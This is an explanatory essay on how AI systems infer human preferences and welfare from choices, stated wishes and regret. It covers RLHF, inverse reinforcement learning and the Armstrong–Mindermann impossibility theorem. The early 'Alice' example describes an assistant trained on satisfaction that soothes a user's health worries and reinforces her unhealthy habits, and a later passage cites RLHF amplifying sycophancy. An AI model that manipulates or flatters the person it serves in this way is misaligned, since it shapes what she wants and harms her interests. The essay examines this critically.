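# Learning What People Want from Choices, Stated Desires and Regret, and Judging When a Person Is Worse Off

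## The problem and the terms it needs

An AI system that acts for someone, by ordering their groceries or ranking what they read, needs some account of what that person wants and what is good for them. Designers can't observe either one directly, so they rely on the choices people make, what people say they want, and how they feel about the outcome afterwards. Economists, psychologists and philosophers argued about how to interpret such evidence long before machine-learning researchers took it up as part of value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. AI complicates the problem because a system in regular contact with a person can change the wants it is supposed to learn.

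*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, a woman with health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells the assistant to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food.

Suppose, going a little beyond the original case, that the assistant places the order. The next morning Alice may be sorry and complain that evenings like that were exactly why she had asked for refusals. Or she may be content, because it had been a bad week and she enjoyed the burger. Her choice favours fast food, but her words support both sides, since she gave the instruction and then cancelled it. Her regret, if she has any, favours the original instruction, but it comes too late to guide the order, and anyone who treats it as decisive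 has to explain why Alice is a better judge in the morning than she was the night before. There is a decent case for either course, but an instruction that the assistant drops the first time she pushes against it is useless to her, and an assistant that holds firm overrules an adult who has changed her mind.

In a second version of the story, the developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, soothing her worries about her health produced more satisfaction than continually encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant soothes her and supports the habit. Alice ends up sincerely satisfied, although she might have found this outcome horrifying when she made her first request. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that the fact that a system satisfies people's expressed preferences cannot show whether it respected those people or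 shaped what they came to want.

### Preferences, policies and rewards

A preference is a ranking of options. A *revealed preference* is a ranking that an observer infers from what a person chooses when other options are available. If Alice orders a burger from a menu that also has salads, an observer would infer that she prefers the burger. A *stated preference* is what a person says they want, in a survey, an instruction or a rating. An *informed preference* is what they would want under specified better conditions, such as full information and clear reasoning. Alice's informed preference might be what she would choose after calmly reviewing her blood tests for an hour. Someone has to specify those conditions, though, and different conditions could give a different answer.

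Machine-learning researchers describe the same subject in more mechanical terms. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as moving between states by taking actions. A *policy*, π, specifies the action the person takes in each state. A *reward function*, R, represents what the person wants by assigning a number to each combination of state and action. The number is a score in the model, and the person need not feel anything that corresponds to it. The *planner*, p, is the process, biases included, that turns the reward function into behaviour, so that p(R) = π. Alice's policy includes ordering fast food on certain evenings. This could be because her reward function scores fast food highly, or because hunger biases her planner towards it.

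*Welfare* means how well a person's life goes for that person. A person is worse off when they have less welfare than in a stated comparison case. Philosophers disagree about whether welfare consists of pleasure, satisfied desires, or goods such as health and friendship.

*Regret* needs more care, because the word has two unrelated uses. In the ordinary sense, which is the one meant here, it is the feeling or statement that one should have chosen otherwise or that things turned out badly. In machine learning, "regret" is a calculated quantity, and to keep the two apart the name for it here is *decision loss*. For a policy π, a reward function R and a starting state s, Armstrong and Mindermann give it as a difference:

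```
decision loss  =  (expected total reward from s under the best policy for R)
                  − (expected total reward from s under π)
```

An example with invented numbers shows how much decision loss and human regret can differ. Suppose a reward function that gives weight to Alice's health scores the salad at 0.6 and the burger at 0.1, and nothing else is at stake. Ordering the burger then has a decision loss of 0.5, whether or not she regrets it. Now suppose she orders the salad and it makes her ill. She will regret it, but if the 0.6 already included a small risk of illness, her decision loss was zero, because the formula compares expected rewards and the salad's was higher. If the two scores were swapped, ordering the burger would have no loss. Calculating a decision loss therefore requires choosing a reward function first, and a low loss is no evidence that the choice was right.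 Human regret is evidence that might help in finding the right reward function.

The best-known training method built on people's stated judgements is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which became famous with ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next they ask people to compare two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and they train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score r. Then they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. The usual reward model puts the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). This depends only on the difference between the scores, so the comparisons show which answer was preferred but not whether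 either was good, and Lambert notes that the "chosen" answer may still be wrong. Paid annotators supply many of the judgements, users add more by clicking a thumb up or down, and some developers now use judgements from other AI models instead, so the preferences in the data often belong to someone other than the person the system will serve. RLHF is now one part of post-training, alongside fine-tuning on example instructions and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Because raters judge answers after reading them, Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to an objective that scores a whole course of events by the person's final view of it. An objective of roughly that kind produced the contented Alice of the second story.

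### Three tasks

"Learning preferences" can refer to at least three tasks: predicting what a person will do, learning what they want, and judging whether they are better off. Success at one does not guarantee success at the next.

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) imagine a smart pantry that records what its owner eats and restocks itself accordingly. It never runs out of milk. But the owner cannot resist Doritos, and until now has limited himself by keeping only a few small bags in the house. Because he eats whatever is there, the pantry gradually shifts to ordering large bags, and then more of them. It predicts very well what he will eat, but its makers promised that it would learn his preferences, and he now eats far more Doritos than he wants to.

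Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem because the designers care about a mental state but their data record behaviour, so inferring the mental state requires a theory of how it produces the behaviour. They compare it with sonar. A submarine crew can measure only the time an echo takes to return, and uses the physics of sound in water to convert that time into a distance. More records of eating would not replace a theory of self-control, just as more echoes would not replace the physics.

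The pantry is fictional, but they also discuss a real audit of Facebook. In the United States, the feed algorithm ranked posts from friends of another race lower, even after the auditors controlled for how much the content interested the user. The same happened in India between Hindus and Muslims. Yet users in the American study said they valued the two groups' posts about equally. Two other results make it less convincing that users were only being polite in the survey and that their clicks were more honest. Facebook's friend-suggestion algorithm, which learns from more deliberate choices, did not show the pattern, and time pressure seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory version of the task. This is fair evidence that hurried, automatic clicking accounts for part of the bias. It does not establish that the deliberate answer is what the person "really" wants, which most people would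 assume when interpreting the data.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider an extreme case of the difference between predicting what a person will do and knowing what they want. An observer knows the person's complete policy, so they can predict every action and would learn nothing more by watching. The observer still cannot infer the person's reward function. An Alice who wants fast food and gets it can behave identically, in every situation, to an Alice who wants to be healthy and gives in. Choosing between them requires a *normative assumption*, which selects between accounts of a person's aims that predict exactly the same behaviour.

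The second task raises a practical question about which evidence to use. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an online experiment, with incentives for participants, in which some AI agents chose for a person using a record of that person's past choices and others using a prompt the person had written. The agents with the past choices did better overall, largely because participants had trouble putting their preferences into words, although the results varied a great deal from person to person. In principle the prompt has the advantage, because words can be as precise as the writer likes and a handful of choices can never determine a whole ranking. The experiment's results concern how well an agent can learn a preference, not whether acting on it benefits the person.

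The third task is to judge when a person is worse off. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asks whether an artificial agent should do what I intend or what is good for me, and he distinguishes instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and moral values. He separates preferences from interests because people want things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction or because they discount the future too steeply. People who have had little all their lives may also come to want little, and a system that judges their welfare by what they want will treat deprivation as contentment. A more ordinary form of the problem arises in recommender systems. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) points out that grouping users by behaviour does not group them by welfare, because two people may go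 to the same restaurants and still differ in how much they dislike the journey relative to how much they enjoy the meal.

Someone who thinks that welfare is just the satisfaction of desire will reply that the third task is the second one done properly. This reply has some merit, but the desire theorist still has to say which desires count, which is what everyone was arguing about in Alice's case. Answering the third question also doesn't settle what the assistant should do. It could be clear both that the burger leaves Alice worse off and that the decision is hers.

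### Four families of methods

Methods for extracting a person's values fall into roughly four families. The first relies on revealed preference and treats behaviour as approximately rational, so a runner who comes fourth was presumably trying to win. The second uses the values people explicitly state. The third uses regret, surprise, joy and similar emotions as signs that an outcome was worse or better than the person had hoped. The fourth specifies an idealising procedure, such as long reflection with full information, and takes the result to be the person's values. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004) is the usual example.

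In everyday life the four indicators mostly agree. Someone who burns a hand on a hot pan regrets it, says so, uses a cloth the next time, and would have endorsed using the cloth after any amount of reflection. This agreement, which makes it natural to assume that all four measure one thing, depends on the circumstances in which people ordinarily live. A powerful AI could change those circumstances a great deal, even without malfunctioning. A world without severe poverty, for example, would be unfamiliar in this way, and most people would like to live in it. In conditions that nobody has lived through, choices, stated values, regret and idealised reflection might each support a different outcome. It would then be unclear which indicator to follow, since much of the trust people place in any one of them comes from its agreement with the rest.

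The methods also fail in ordinary settings if one applies them naively. Some of the Chicago White Sox players in the 1919 World Series were trying to lose. Nobody takes a defendant's courtroom statements as a candid report of his values, and people buy tickets to films that frighten them. Human observers correct for all this without much effort, but they cannot write down the rule they are using and do not always agree about when it applies, which makes it hard to turn into code. Some conclude that patching the methods case by case will not be enough, and that the work needs a theory of what a person's values are, so that there is a standard for judging whether a method gets them right.

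People disagree about how complete that theory has to be. Defenders of idealising procedures point out that people given good conditions for reflection could work out the theory themselves, and could look for flaws in their own setup as they went. The worry is that these people might come under social pressure, or change so much that nobody today would accept their conclusions. Since we can conceive of those failures from outside the procedure, its output cannot simply be the definition of a person's values. That seems right about definitions, but it leaves room for a middle position, in which people today need to settle a core of considerations in advance and can leave the rest to the procedure.

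Another response is to use all four families together, because they have different faults and the average of many poor guesses is often more accurate than one careful guess. This is probably good advice for ordinary decisions. But averaging works best when the errors are independent, and an assistant like the one in the second Alice story removes that independence. By soothing Alice, it changes what she orders, what she says she wants and whether she is sorry afterwards, all in the same direction, so an average of the three would show no problem.

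## Revealed preference: what choices show, and on what assumptions

Of these kinds of evidence, choice has the oldest formal theory. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed rebuilding the theory of consumer demand without utility, the unobservable satisfaction that earlier economists assumed shoppers maximise. He argued that prices and purchases were enough, as long as the purchases did not contradict one another. Samuelson wanted to avoid claims about what goes on in a shopper's head, but later economists, and then the designers of AI systems, used his idea to infer from people's purchases what they want and often what is good for them.

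### Testing purchases for consistency

Economists call Samuelson's requirement the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. If a person buys a basket of goods x when a different basket y costs no more, they must never buy y when x costs no more. We can show a violation with a shop that sells two goods, writing (1, 4) for a basket with one unit of the first good and four of the second.

| Prices | Cost of (1, 4) | Cost of (4, 1) | The shopper buys |
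|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) on Monday | 9 | 6 | (1, 4) |
| (2, 1) on Tuesday | 6 | 9 | (4, 1) |

Each day the shopper pays 9 for one basket when she could have had the other for 6. Monday's purchase implies that she prefers (1, 4) to (4, 1), and Tuesday's implies the reverse, so no single ranking fits both. She isn't necessarily confused. Both times she bought mostly the more expensive good, perhaps because she took a high price as a sign of quality, or because she was buying presents and wanted them to look expensive.

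The weak axiom compares baskets two at a time, so it can miss inconsistencies among three or more. With three or more goods, a shopper can reveal a preference for A over B, for B over C and for C over A even though no two purchases contradict each other. The *generalised axiom*, which Hal Varian formulated in 1982, rules out such cycles. Suppose a chain of baskets leads from x to y, and the person bought each one when the next was affordable. Then x must not have been cheaper than y when the person bought y. The axiom also allows for ties, so a person who is indifferent between two baskets can buy either without violating it.

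Sydney Afriat had already proved, in 1967, what passing such a test amounts to. Take any finite list of purchases, with prices p₁, p₂, … and baskets x₁, x₂, …. Afriat's theorem, in its modern form, states that the purchases satisfy the generalised axiom exactly when some utility function exists that every purchase maximises within its budget. The function can always be one that is continuous and concave and rises with the quantity of each good. Both conditions hold exactly when there are numbers Uᵢ, and positive numbers λᵢ, such that for every pair of purchases i and j:

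```
U_j  ≤  U_i + λ_i × (cost of basket j at prices i  −  cost of basket i at prices i)
```

Here Uᵢ is the utility of basket i and λᵢ is what an extra unit of money was worth to the person at the time. A computer can check these inequalities for thousands of purchases. For the shopper above, they are U₂ ≤ U₁ − 3λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 3λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive. Afriat also proposed measuring how serious a violation is by the share of the budget an observer must treat as wasted to remove the contradiction. In this case the share is a third, because 6 is two thirds of 9.

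If a shopper's purchases pass the test, the theorem guarantees that some utility function fits them. The proof builds that function from the purchases themselves, and nothing in it connects the function to how well the shopper's life is going. A smoker who buys a pack every day and spends the rest of his money steadily can pass. So can a woman who does all her shopping for her elderly mother, and the function that fits her purchases will describe her mother's tastes. A pass is even less informative if prices stay fixed while a person's income rises and they always spend all of it, because no pattern of buying could then fail the test.

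### What a choice depends on besides preference

Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher, argued from the 1970s onwards that even inferring a preference from a choice requires knowledge that choices do not supply. In one of his examples, a guest offered a fruit basket takes an apple if two are left, but takes nothing if there is only one, out of politeness. The extra apple, which she does not take, reverses her choice between an apple and nothing, so she would fail a consistency test even though her behaviour makes sense.

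A menu can also change what a person believes. Sen imagines someone who accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea. If the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine, the person might well have gone home, having learned something about the host. Beliefs affect choices even when the menu stays the same. The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses the case of Romeo, who chooses death because he thinks Juliet is dead. An observer who knew only what Romeo did would conclude that he preferred death to a life with Juliet.

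Sen's objection from commitment goes further, because it applies even when the person has the facts right. Someone may refuse to buy cheap clothes made by forced labour even though wearing them would not make her feel any worse. She acts on principle, and may know she is giving something up. Her choice shows what she values in a broad sense, but if we treated it as a measure of her welfare, we would count her sacrifice as a gain.

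A defender of revealed preference can answer the fruit-basket case by describing the options more finely. Taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different acts, so the guest never faced the same choice twice. This is a good answer, but if every change in the menu creates new options, nobody ever faces the same choice twice and no behaviour could violate the axioms. The observer has to limit the redescriptions to differences that matter to the person, and would have to learn which differences matter from something other than the choices.

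### Welfare from inconsistent choices

In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to rank options even when a person's choices are inconsistent. They separate the options from "ancillary conditions", which are features of the setting such as the time of day, the order of a list or which option is the default. They count x as *unambiguously chosen* over y only if the person never chooses y when both are available, whatever the setting. If Alice takes the salad whenever she orders in the morning and the burger whenever she orders at night, the method does not rank the two. But if she never takes a stale sandwich when either is on offer, the sandwich ranks below both.

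The method avoids a claim about which Alice is the real one, but it offers the least guidance where people most want it. The more a person's choices shift with the setting, the fewer pairs of options the method can rank. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an analyst to discard some choices when evidence other than the choices themselves shows that the person misunderstood the options. Their example is the American visitor to London who looks left and steps in front of a car coming from the right, a choice that doesn't show a preference for being hit.

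Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that behavioural welfare economics, which tries to judge welfare from choices that are partly mistaken, depends on an unjustified assumption. It models a person as a perfectly rational agent with stable preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts what the agent does. The economist then tries to remove the distortions and identify the preferences inside. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden consider a cafeteria where customers take cake or fruit depending on which comes first. Even with unlimited attention, information and self-control, a customer might still feel more like cake when she sees it first. She has made no error of reasoning, so correcting her errors will not reveal a preference that stays the same whichever comes first.

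This objection applies when an analyst discards some choices in order to rank more options. If the analyst discards a choice because the person was not at their best, the analyst needs a view about what their best is. The objection does not apply to the pedestrian, who would immediately say he had made a mistake, or to Bernheim and Rangel's basic ranking, which does not depend on any claim about an inner agent.

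### Inverse reinforcement learning

Machine-learning researchers came to the same problem from engineering. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function and an algorithm finds behaviour that scores highly. For many tasks, such as scrambling an egg, nobody knows how to write a suitable reward function. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts from demonstrations of the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces how economists had independently developed nearly the same mathematics to study decisions that unfold over time.

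Both groups want a reward function because it can be used in situations the data do not cover. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars very heavily, so there is little record of how people behave under a lower tax. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated what Danish drivers want from cars, then calculated that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. The largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and reported routes that were 16 to 24 per cent better.

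Real people do not choose the same thing every time, and most of this work handles the variation with a noisy-choice rule. The probability of choosing an option a is proportional to exp(βR(a)), so that:

```
P(a)  =  exp(β R(a)) / [sum of exp(β R(b)) over all available options b]
```

The rule has many names, including softmax, logit and Boltzmann rationality. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the option with the highest reward. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always picking the best option. The RLHF reward model described earlier is the case with two options and β fixed at 1.

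Suppose someone who can have a doughnut or a salad takes the doughnut 80 per cent of the time. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the sum at the bottom:

```
0.8 / 0.2  =  exp(β × [R(doughnut) − R(salad)])
β × [R(doughnut) − R(salad)]  =  ln 4  ≈  1.39
```

The data fix only the product of β and the difference in reward. If β is 1, the doughnut's reward is 1.39 higher. If β is 2, the gap is 0.69 and the person chooses more reliably for a gap of any given size. If β were −1, the person would be worse off with the doughnut and would tend to choose whatever was worse for them. Researchers exclude negative values by assuming that people tend to choose what they want, an assumption that does not come from the choice data.

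When choices have consequences, the observer learns even less, because the log odds then measure the gap in total value, which includes everything the person expects to follow from each option. Rawat and Rust show that many different reward functions produce exactly the same behaviour. A trivial one sets the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it, here ln 0.8 for the doughnut and ln 0.2 for the salad. This function fits the choices perfectly because it is only the behaviour written in another form.

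Reward functions that fit a person's choices equally well can predict different behavior once circumstances change. For example, one person might get a unit of reward for eating at a café, while another gets it for turning into the café's street and loses it on leaving without a meal. On an ordinary day they behave identically. If the council then closes the street, so that turning in leads straight back to where they started, the person who wanted the meal stops going that way, while the other keeps turning in. Observing people in two sufficiently different environments can identify the reward function up to a constant, but only if the observer already has the right choice rule. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, similarly argues that RLHF is not welfare analysis unless the learned reward has a structural interpretation, meaning that it corresponds to something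 in an account of how the person decides.

### The doughnut shop

The noisy-choice rule treats departures from the best option as random, but many human lapses follow a pattern. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) modeled people whose preferences shift as a temptation gets closer. Their model divides a reward d steps in the future by 1 + kd, where k sets how impatient the person is. If k = 1 and each step is a day, the person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

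Their test case is a walk to lunch. The shortest way to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop, and each meal has an immediate reward and a delayed one. The following numbers are invented to show how the model works. A doughnut is worth 6 at once and −2 a step later, for a total of 4. The café is worth 2 at once and 6 a step later, for a total of 8. The doughnut shop is three steps from the start, the café is five, and k is 1.

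| Where the walker is | Value of the doughnut | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6/4 − 2/5 = 1.10 | 2/6 + 6/7 = 1.19 |
| At the doughnut shop's door | 6/1 − 2/2 = 5.00 | 2/3 + 6/4 = 2.17 |

The walker sets off for the café, reaches the doughnut shop and goes in. Evans and colleagues call this walker naive for failing to foresee the change. A sophisticated walker with the same tastes foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

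They then gave the model three walks by one person, two ending at the doughnut shop and one, after a detour, at the café. Counting choices alone suggests that the person preferred the doughnut shop, and the noisy-choice rule would put β times the reward gap at ln 2. Because of the detour, the model that allows for temptation instead gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. Someone who simply liked doughnuts better would have no reason to walk further to avoid them, so a model without temptation has to treat the detour as noise.

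When Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, 54 per cent said that the walker preferred the café. This is reasonable evidence that people do not just count choices, since counting would have produced a clear majority for the doughnut. It hardly shows that people share the model's conclusion, because the result is compatible with an even split. Evans and colleagues give a margin of 7 points either way, and the usual formula for a 95 per cent interval gives nearly 14 with 50 people. In another experiment, people who saw a single walk and knew nothing about the walker often explained it by a false belief. For example, the walker might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed.

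The model's answer may not be justified, because the model defines the person's preference as the undiscounted sum of rewards and counts the pull at the shop door as a bias. Many people would agree about the doughnut, but the program again assumes a rational agent inside a psychological shell. A walker who believes in living for the moment could object that their preference at the door is the one that counts. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem implies that no further record of walks would settle this disagreement.

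### What raters compare

An observer can also be wrong about what people are evaluating when they choose. Researchers who train robots and game-playing systems often show people two short clips of behaviour and ask which is better. The standard model assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, a car that was about to crash is only scraped. Only the second clip contains any damage, so the first has the higher total, yet most people would say the second shows better driving.

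Knox and colleagues proposed that raters respond to decision loss instead. When actions have predictable results, the decision loss of a clip is:

```
decision loss  =  (best total reward available from the start of the clip)
                  − (reward during the clip + best total reward available from its end)
```

The speeding car has a large loss because the best it can still achieve is so much worse than it was a moment earlier.

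To compare the two models, the experimenters taught people a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and every move lost a point or two. After they removed participants who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 comparisons from 50 people remained. The average prediction error on comparisons held back for testing was 0.57 for decision loss and 0.62 for summed reward, where guessing scores 0.69 and lower is better. This means the decision-loss model typically gave about 57 per cent probability to the answer the person chose, against 54 per cent for summed reward and 50 for guessing. Decision loss predicted better, but only slightly, and the result comes from a single game in which everyone had been taught the correct reward. Both models led to nearly optimal play when given enough comparisons, but decision loss did so more often when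 there were few.

The mathematical argument for decision loss is stronger than the evidence from the measured gap. Suppose a game ends when the player reaches a goal, and the reward is either −1 or +1 per step. Under either reward, two clips of equal length have equal totals, so a summed-reward model cannot use them to distinguish the rewards. Yet the best play is to hurry to the goal under the first reward and to avoid it under the second. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons made according to decision loss would always identify a reward function with the right optimal behaviour. Raters can only supply such comparisons if they recognise good play, which becomes less likely as tasks get harder.

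If raters do not fit the model, researchers can look for a better model or change the raters. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) took the second approach. In groups of about 40, showing people each clip's summed reward or decision loss made their answers fit that quantity more closely. This required knowing the true reward, which RLHF is supposed to discover. In groups of ten, training people to calculate one of the two quantities also shifted their answers in the same game. In a new game, only the training in summed reward still had a clear effect.

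The easiest method was to reword the question. The experimenters asked which path had better immediate outcomes, or which reflected better decision-making, instead of which path people preferred. With nine people in each group, only the wording about immediate outcomes had a statistically significant effect on how well the answers fitted the corresponding model. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to bring out a third model instead moved people significantly towards decision loss.

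Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their interventions change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. This is plausible in their experiments, because everyone had learned the same reward beforehand and the interventions did not change it. Outside the laboratory, nobody has the true reward to check against, so a change in how someone answers would look the same as a change in what they want. The reworded questions also probably measure different things, rather than one thing more or less accurately, since a person can sensibly prefer the path with the lucky ending and still say that the other path showed better judgement.

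### When the choice model is wrong

No available model of human choice is correct in detail. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a complete model would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. Anyone who infers rewards from behaviour therefore relies on small errors in the model causing only small errors in the inferred rewards.

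Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a tiny error in the choice model can produce a huge error in the inferred reward. But their proof uses a contrived case in which the person's behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the observer happens to record. They also prove that, under a smoothness condition, the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the average error in the model. Roughly, the condition is that an action which loses its appeal as some reward rises does not regain it as that reward rises further. Many biases seem to satisfy this condition, although Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that does not.

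The researchers checked the hopeful result with simulated short-sighted and overconfident players, and then with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft. The people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed expert play would misread where they were trying to land. As the researchers made the assumed model more like the way the ten people actually flew, it inferred the intended landing place with steadily greater accuracy.

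Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic, concluding in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the choice model can lead to very large errors in the reward. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a large error. Hong and colleagues measure error as the numerical distance between two reward functions. Multiplying every reward by 100 makes this distance very large but doesn't change which behaviour is best. Two reward functions very close to zero but with opposite signs are almost the same by this measure, yet they lead to opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate use a measure that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which real data rarely provide.

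Skalse and Abate have the better case on the choice of measure, because an assistant will act on the ranking and not on the numbers. Their result is about what an observer can guarantee, though, and a method without a guarantee may still work on most people most of the time. The Lunar Lander experiment is mild evidence that such a method can work in a game with one unknown quantity. It is much weaker evidence that one can infer what someone wants out of life.

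The same trouble appears in RLHF, where the fitted model always returns a ranking, even when the raters have none. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, their choices violate the generalised axiom, but the usual fitting procedure discards the cycle and assigns scores anyway. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that the scores then depend partly on which pairs the raters saw and how often. When raters have limited attention and the model ignores this, the procedure can rank B above A even though the raters would judge A best after deliberation. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four answers in two groups. On average the raters' log odds favour the first group, largely because of one pair on which 98 per cent agree, but the best-fitting scores are lower for that group. Both cases are constructed, so they show that such reversals can happen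 but not how common they are.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a partial remedy. Developers usually give β a single fixed value for the whole dataset, as if every judgement were equally reliable. The paper proposes lowering β for comparisons in which a bias probably influenced the rater, so that they count for less. This seems a sensible improvement where the bias is well understood, such as a liking for longer answers regardless of their content. But as when Bernheim and Rangel discard choices, someone has to decide which judgements to trust less, and a low β discounts a rater's unusual but sincere preference just as it discounts a mistake.

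## Why behaviour alone cannot separate aims from mistakes

Every method described so far for inferring a reward from choices assumes a rule for how people turn wants into actions, such as the noisy-choice rule or the model of temptation. If the rule is wrong, the inferred reward can be wrong too. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that we cannot solve this problem by learning the rule from behaviour as well, because behaviour alone does not determine both the rule and the reward.

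### The theorem

In their model a person is a pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the planner can be any function that turns a reward function into a policy. The observer knows the complete policy π, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. A pair is *compatible* with the policy if p(R) = π. The theorem is:

```
For every policy π and every reward function R,
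there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
```

To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function R, so that p(R) = π. The second part of the theorem is that any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function. Knowing everything a person would do therefore rules out no reward function, and rules out only those planners that could never produce the behaviour.

Working with probabilities does not get around this. To judge how well R explains the policy, an observer has to consider every planner, weighted by how likely it is:

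```
P(π | R)  =  sum over all planners p of  P(π | R, p) × P(p)
```

An observer cannot get the planner weights P(p) from behaviour. Suppose there are four possible policies and the observer treats all planners as equally likely. For any R, a quarter of the planners produce the observed policy, so every R explains it equally well and the observer's beliefs about R do not change.

### What acting on a guess can cost

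An assistant that has to act anyway might look for a course of action that is tolerable whatever the person wants. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) had already proved a limit on this approach for an agent whose reward signal may be faulty. In the paper's example, a household robot gets high reward readings in the shower. It can't tell whether standing in the shower is valuable or the reading is wrong, and it has the same doubt about any reading it gets for baking cakes. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to people, where the unknown planner takes the place of the unknown fault.

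The proof pairs each reward function R with its reverse, −R. Let M be the highest expected total reward that any policy can earn under R, let m be the lowest, and let V be what the assistant's own policy earns. If −R is the truth, the best achievable total is −m and the assistant gets −V. So:

```
decision loss if R is true    =  M − V
decision loss if −R is true   =  V − m
sum of the two                =  M − m
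```

M − m is also the most that any policy could lose under R. The two losses add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half that. If we pick the R with the largest M − m, we get the bound that, whatever the assistant does, its decision loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

Suppose the assistant orders one dinner, and either the salad scores 1 and the burger −1, or the reverse. An assistant that commits to the salad loses either nothing or 2, the worst possible loss. One that tosses a coin has an expected loss of 1 in either case. Half the worst loss is the best that a very cautious assistant can guarantee, while one that confidently maximises a compatible reward function may lose the full 2. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a similar example with two places, only one of which is valuable. An agent that doesn't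 know which can do no better than alternate between them, and it loses half the attainable value in either case.

This is a worst-case bound that assumes the candidates include the reverse of every reward function. It doesn't show that the reverse is likely. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft noted that this part contained little new and recommended that they put more emphasis on their argument about simplicity. That seems right, because most people first react to the theorem by thinking that the planner in the proof is silly and that any sensible method would ignore it.

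### Five accounts of the same orders

A small example shows how silly the alternatives are, and how much depends on excluding them. Suppose that Alice always orders the salad in the morning and the burger at night, and that these are the only decisions she ever makes. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" pairs directly from a policy:

- An *indifferent* planner, with a reward of zero for everything. Alice wants nothing and orders by rote.
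- A *greedy* planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever Alice does and 0 for anything else. She wants exactly what she orders.
- The exact negation of the greedy pair. The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever Alice does. Every order she places is a mistake.

The table adds an account that many people would find sensible, given her health problems, and its negation. Each pair of numbers gives the reward for the salad, then the burger.

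| Account | Morning | Night | How the planner chooses | What an assistant maximising this reward would order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Salad in the morning, burger at night, regardless of reward | Anything |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Highest reward | Salad, then burger |
| Greedy, negated | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Lowest reward | Burger, then salad |
| Sensible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Highest in the morning, lowest at night | Salad both times |
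| Sensible, negated | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Lowest in the morning, highest at night | Burger both times |

All five accounts predict the same behaviour without error, but together they recommend every possible combination of two meals. Negating both the planner and the reward function always preserves the behaviour. The negated planner −p maps any reward function to the behaviour p would produce for its negative, so given −R it returns p(R).

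The last row is less absurd than the two greedy ones. It describes Alice as someone who likes burgers, has decided on reflection that she would rather enjoy her dinners, and orders salad in the morning only because she is anxious then. Her friends could disagree about whether this description is right, and no list of her orders would settle the question.

### Why more observation does not help

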